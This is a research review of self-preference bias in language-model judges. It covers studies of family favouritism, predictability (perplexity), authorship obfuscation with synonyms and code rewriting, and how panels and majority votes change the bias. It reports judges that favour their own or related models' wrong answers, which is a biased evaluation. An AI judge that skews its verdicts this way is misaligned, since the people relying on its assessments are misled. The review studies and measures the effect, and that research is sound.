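*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares judges on the same answers, so it needs no quality score. Four open-weight families each supplied answers and judges, and no judge saw its own text. An answer's support is its average share of the vote in pairwise comparisons. The last column instead compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others.

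| Family | Support from own family's judge | Support from other judges | Extra support | Naive comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The Qwen and Yi judges gave related models the same extra support, although the naive comparison makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. The naive figures differ because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The average extra support was 6.7 percentage points. On a subset of answers that people had rated without knowing who wrote them, controlling for those ratings didn't reduce the effect.

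Quality thus explains much of the raw favouritism, but probably not all of it. Awuni and colleagues cite Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, who found that on tasks with checkable answers, models prefer their own answers partly because those answers are better. Awuni and colleagues tested only open-ended questions.

### Do judges just like predictable text?

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges prefer text they find predictable, and that they favour their own text because it is usually predictable to them. Most of the open models they tested gave more votes to low-perplexity answers, and several did so more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most of these judges favoured their own answers no more than other models' answers. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the highest bias score, so they couldn't test the explanation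 on it.

The family experiment partly supports this idea. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text by related models as to text by other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the estimated family preference fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained significant. They don't claim that predictability caused 61% of the preference. Related models may agree on what a good answer contains, in which case the judge would find such an answer predictable and also prefer it.

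Predictability also accounts for only part of judges' choices in general. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. Judges still favoured English over Chinese answers when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Both explanations can be true, and their relative importance probably depends on the task. A familiar writing style may sway a judge when a medical question has no agreed answer. When the text is a program, it seems more likely to matter that the judge overlooks the same mistake it missed while writing. An experiment that changed a text's predictability without changing its quality would help separate the two explanations.

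### Changing the words

If recognition or familiar wording causes the preference, disguising the text should reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Judges compared a right answer with a wrong one, each shown with its reasoning, and the researchers focused on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. In these cases, judges that claimed an answer as their own also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

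A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, which made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The table gives the results for the four judges with published percentages.

| Judge | Chose own wrong answer, before → after | Recognised own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% → 66.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% → 67.8% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
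| GPT-oss-20B | 71.7% → 68.6% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% → 36.1% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The bias fell by 3 to 7 percentage points, so three of the judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mahbub and Feng attribute the reduction to weaker recognition, but Mistral's results fit that explanation poorly. Mistral hardly ever identified its own answers, yet it preferred its own wrong answers as often as Kimi did, and its preference fell the most.

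In 2,500 blind comparisons, human raters found no difference in quality between the original answers and the versions with synonyms. Changes to a judge's own answers also affected its judgments more than changes to other models' answers did, which suggests that lower quality does not fully explain the effect.

Across all pairs with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points. It fell for some others, because a preference for one's own answer helps when that answer is right. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest judges in the study, lost 2.8 points.

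A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the competitor's answer in its own style, made the judge better at identifying its own answer and more likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. Mahbub and Feng conclude that a judge that can't rely on style chooses the answer it agrees with. The paraphrase may also have weakened the competitor's reasoning, and their human check focused on the synonyms. But another test supports a separate role for style. When the researchers paired the competitor's correct option with the judge's reasoning, and the judge's wrong option with the competitor's reasoning, the three stronger models moved towards the correct option.

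Disguising code is easier to check because researchers can test whether the rewritten program still works. An outside model rewrote programs by two Llama models, keeping the comments, and the researchers discarded the 2% whose output changed. Llama 3.3 70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5. It chose the correct program in 22.7% of cases before the rewriting and 54.5% after. Its recognition of its own programs barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only about 22 pairs, and the rewriting made no difference against some other competing models.

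### From one judge to a group vote

How much a judge's bias affects a group's decision depends on who else votes. Suppose five judges vote independently between two equally good answers, A and B, and the majority wins. An unbiased judge picks A 50% of the time, and a judge from A's model family picks it 57% of the time. A panel with one judge from A's family and four unbiased judges is less biased than that one judge. It picks A 52.6% of the time, because the biased judge changes the result only when the other four split evenly. If all five judges belong to A's family, the panel picks A 63% of the time, which makes it more biased than any of its members.

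On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. Only one of the five was a GPT judge, so whenever the majority wrongly passed GPT-5's code, at least two judges from other families had made the same mistake. The remaining ratio of 4.18 therefore doesn't reflect GPT-5's favouritism alone. On IFEval, none of the reductions was clear.

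The choice of judges can also change who wins. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge from the same model family as one candidate disagreed with a balanced panel on 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference may not explain all of these disagreements, because replacing a judge also changes the panel's other biases. With Gemma as the only judge, the verdict differed from the balanced panel's on 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma tended to choose whichever answer came first.

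Agents may favor their own answers more when they vote between answers than when they mark each one separately. Among the open-weight judges on IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when they compared two answers than when they checked one answer against criteria. A group could therefore have agents check each answer separately and count the passes, leaving out each agent's verdict on its own answer. This would not remove the preference for answers from related models, and excluding verdicts on those answers too could leave a small group with few voters.

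All of these judges worked alone on finished texts. An agent in a debate may have spent several rounds defending its answer, which could strengthen its preference for its own text, and it may also have read good objections, which could weaken that preference.

These experiments also do not show whether disguising answers would help in a discussion. Changing two words would not hide an answer from an agent whose message history still contains the original. The agent could also vote for the altered copy because it still judges the answer correct, and rewording that preserves the meaning cannot prevent this.
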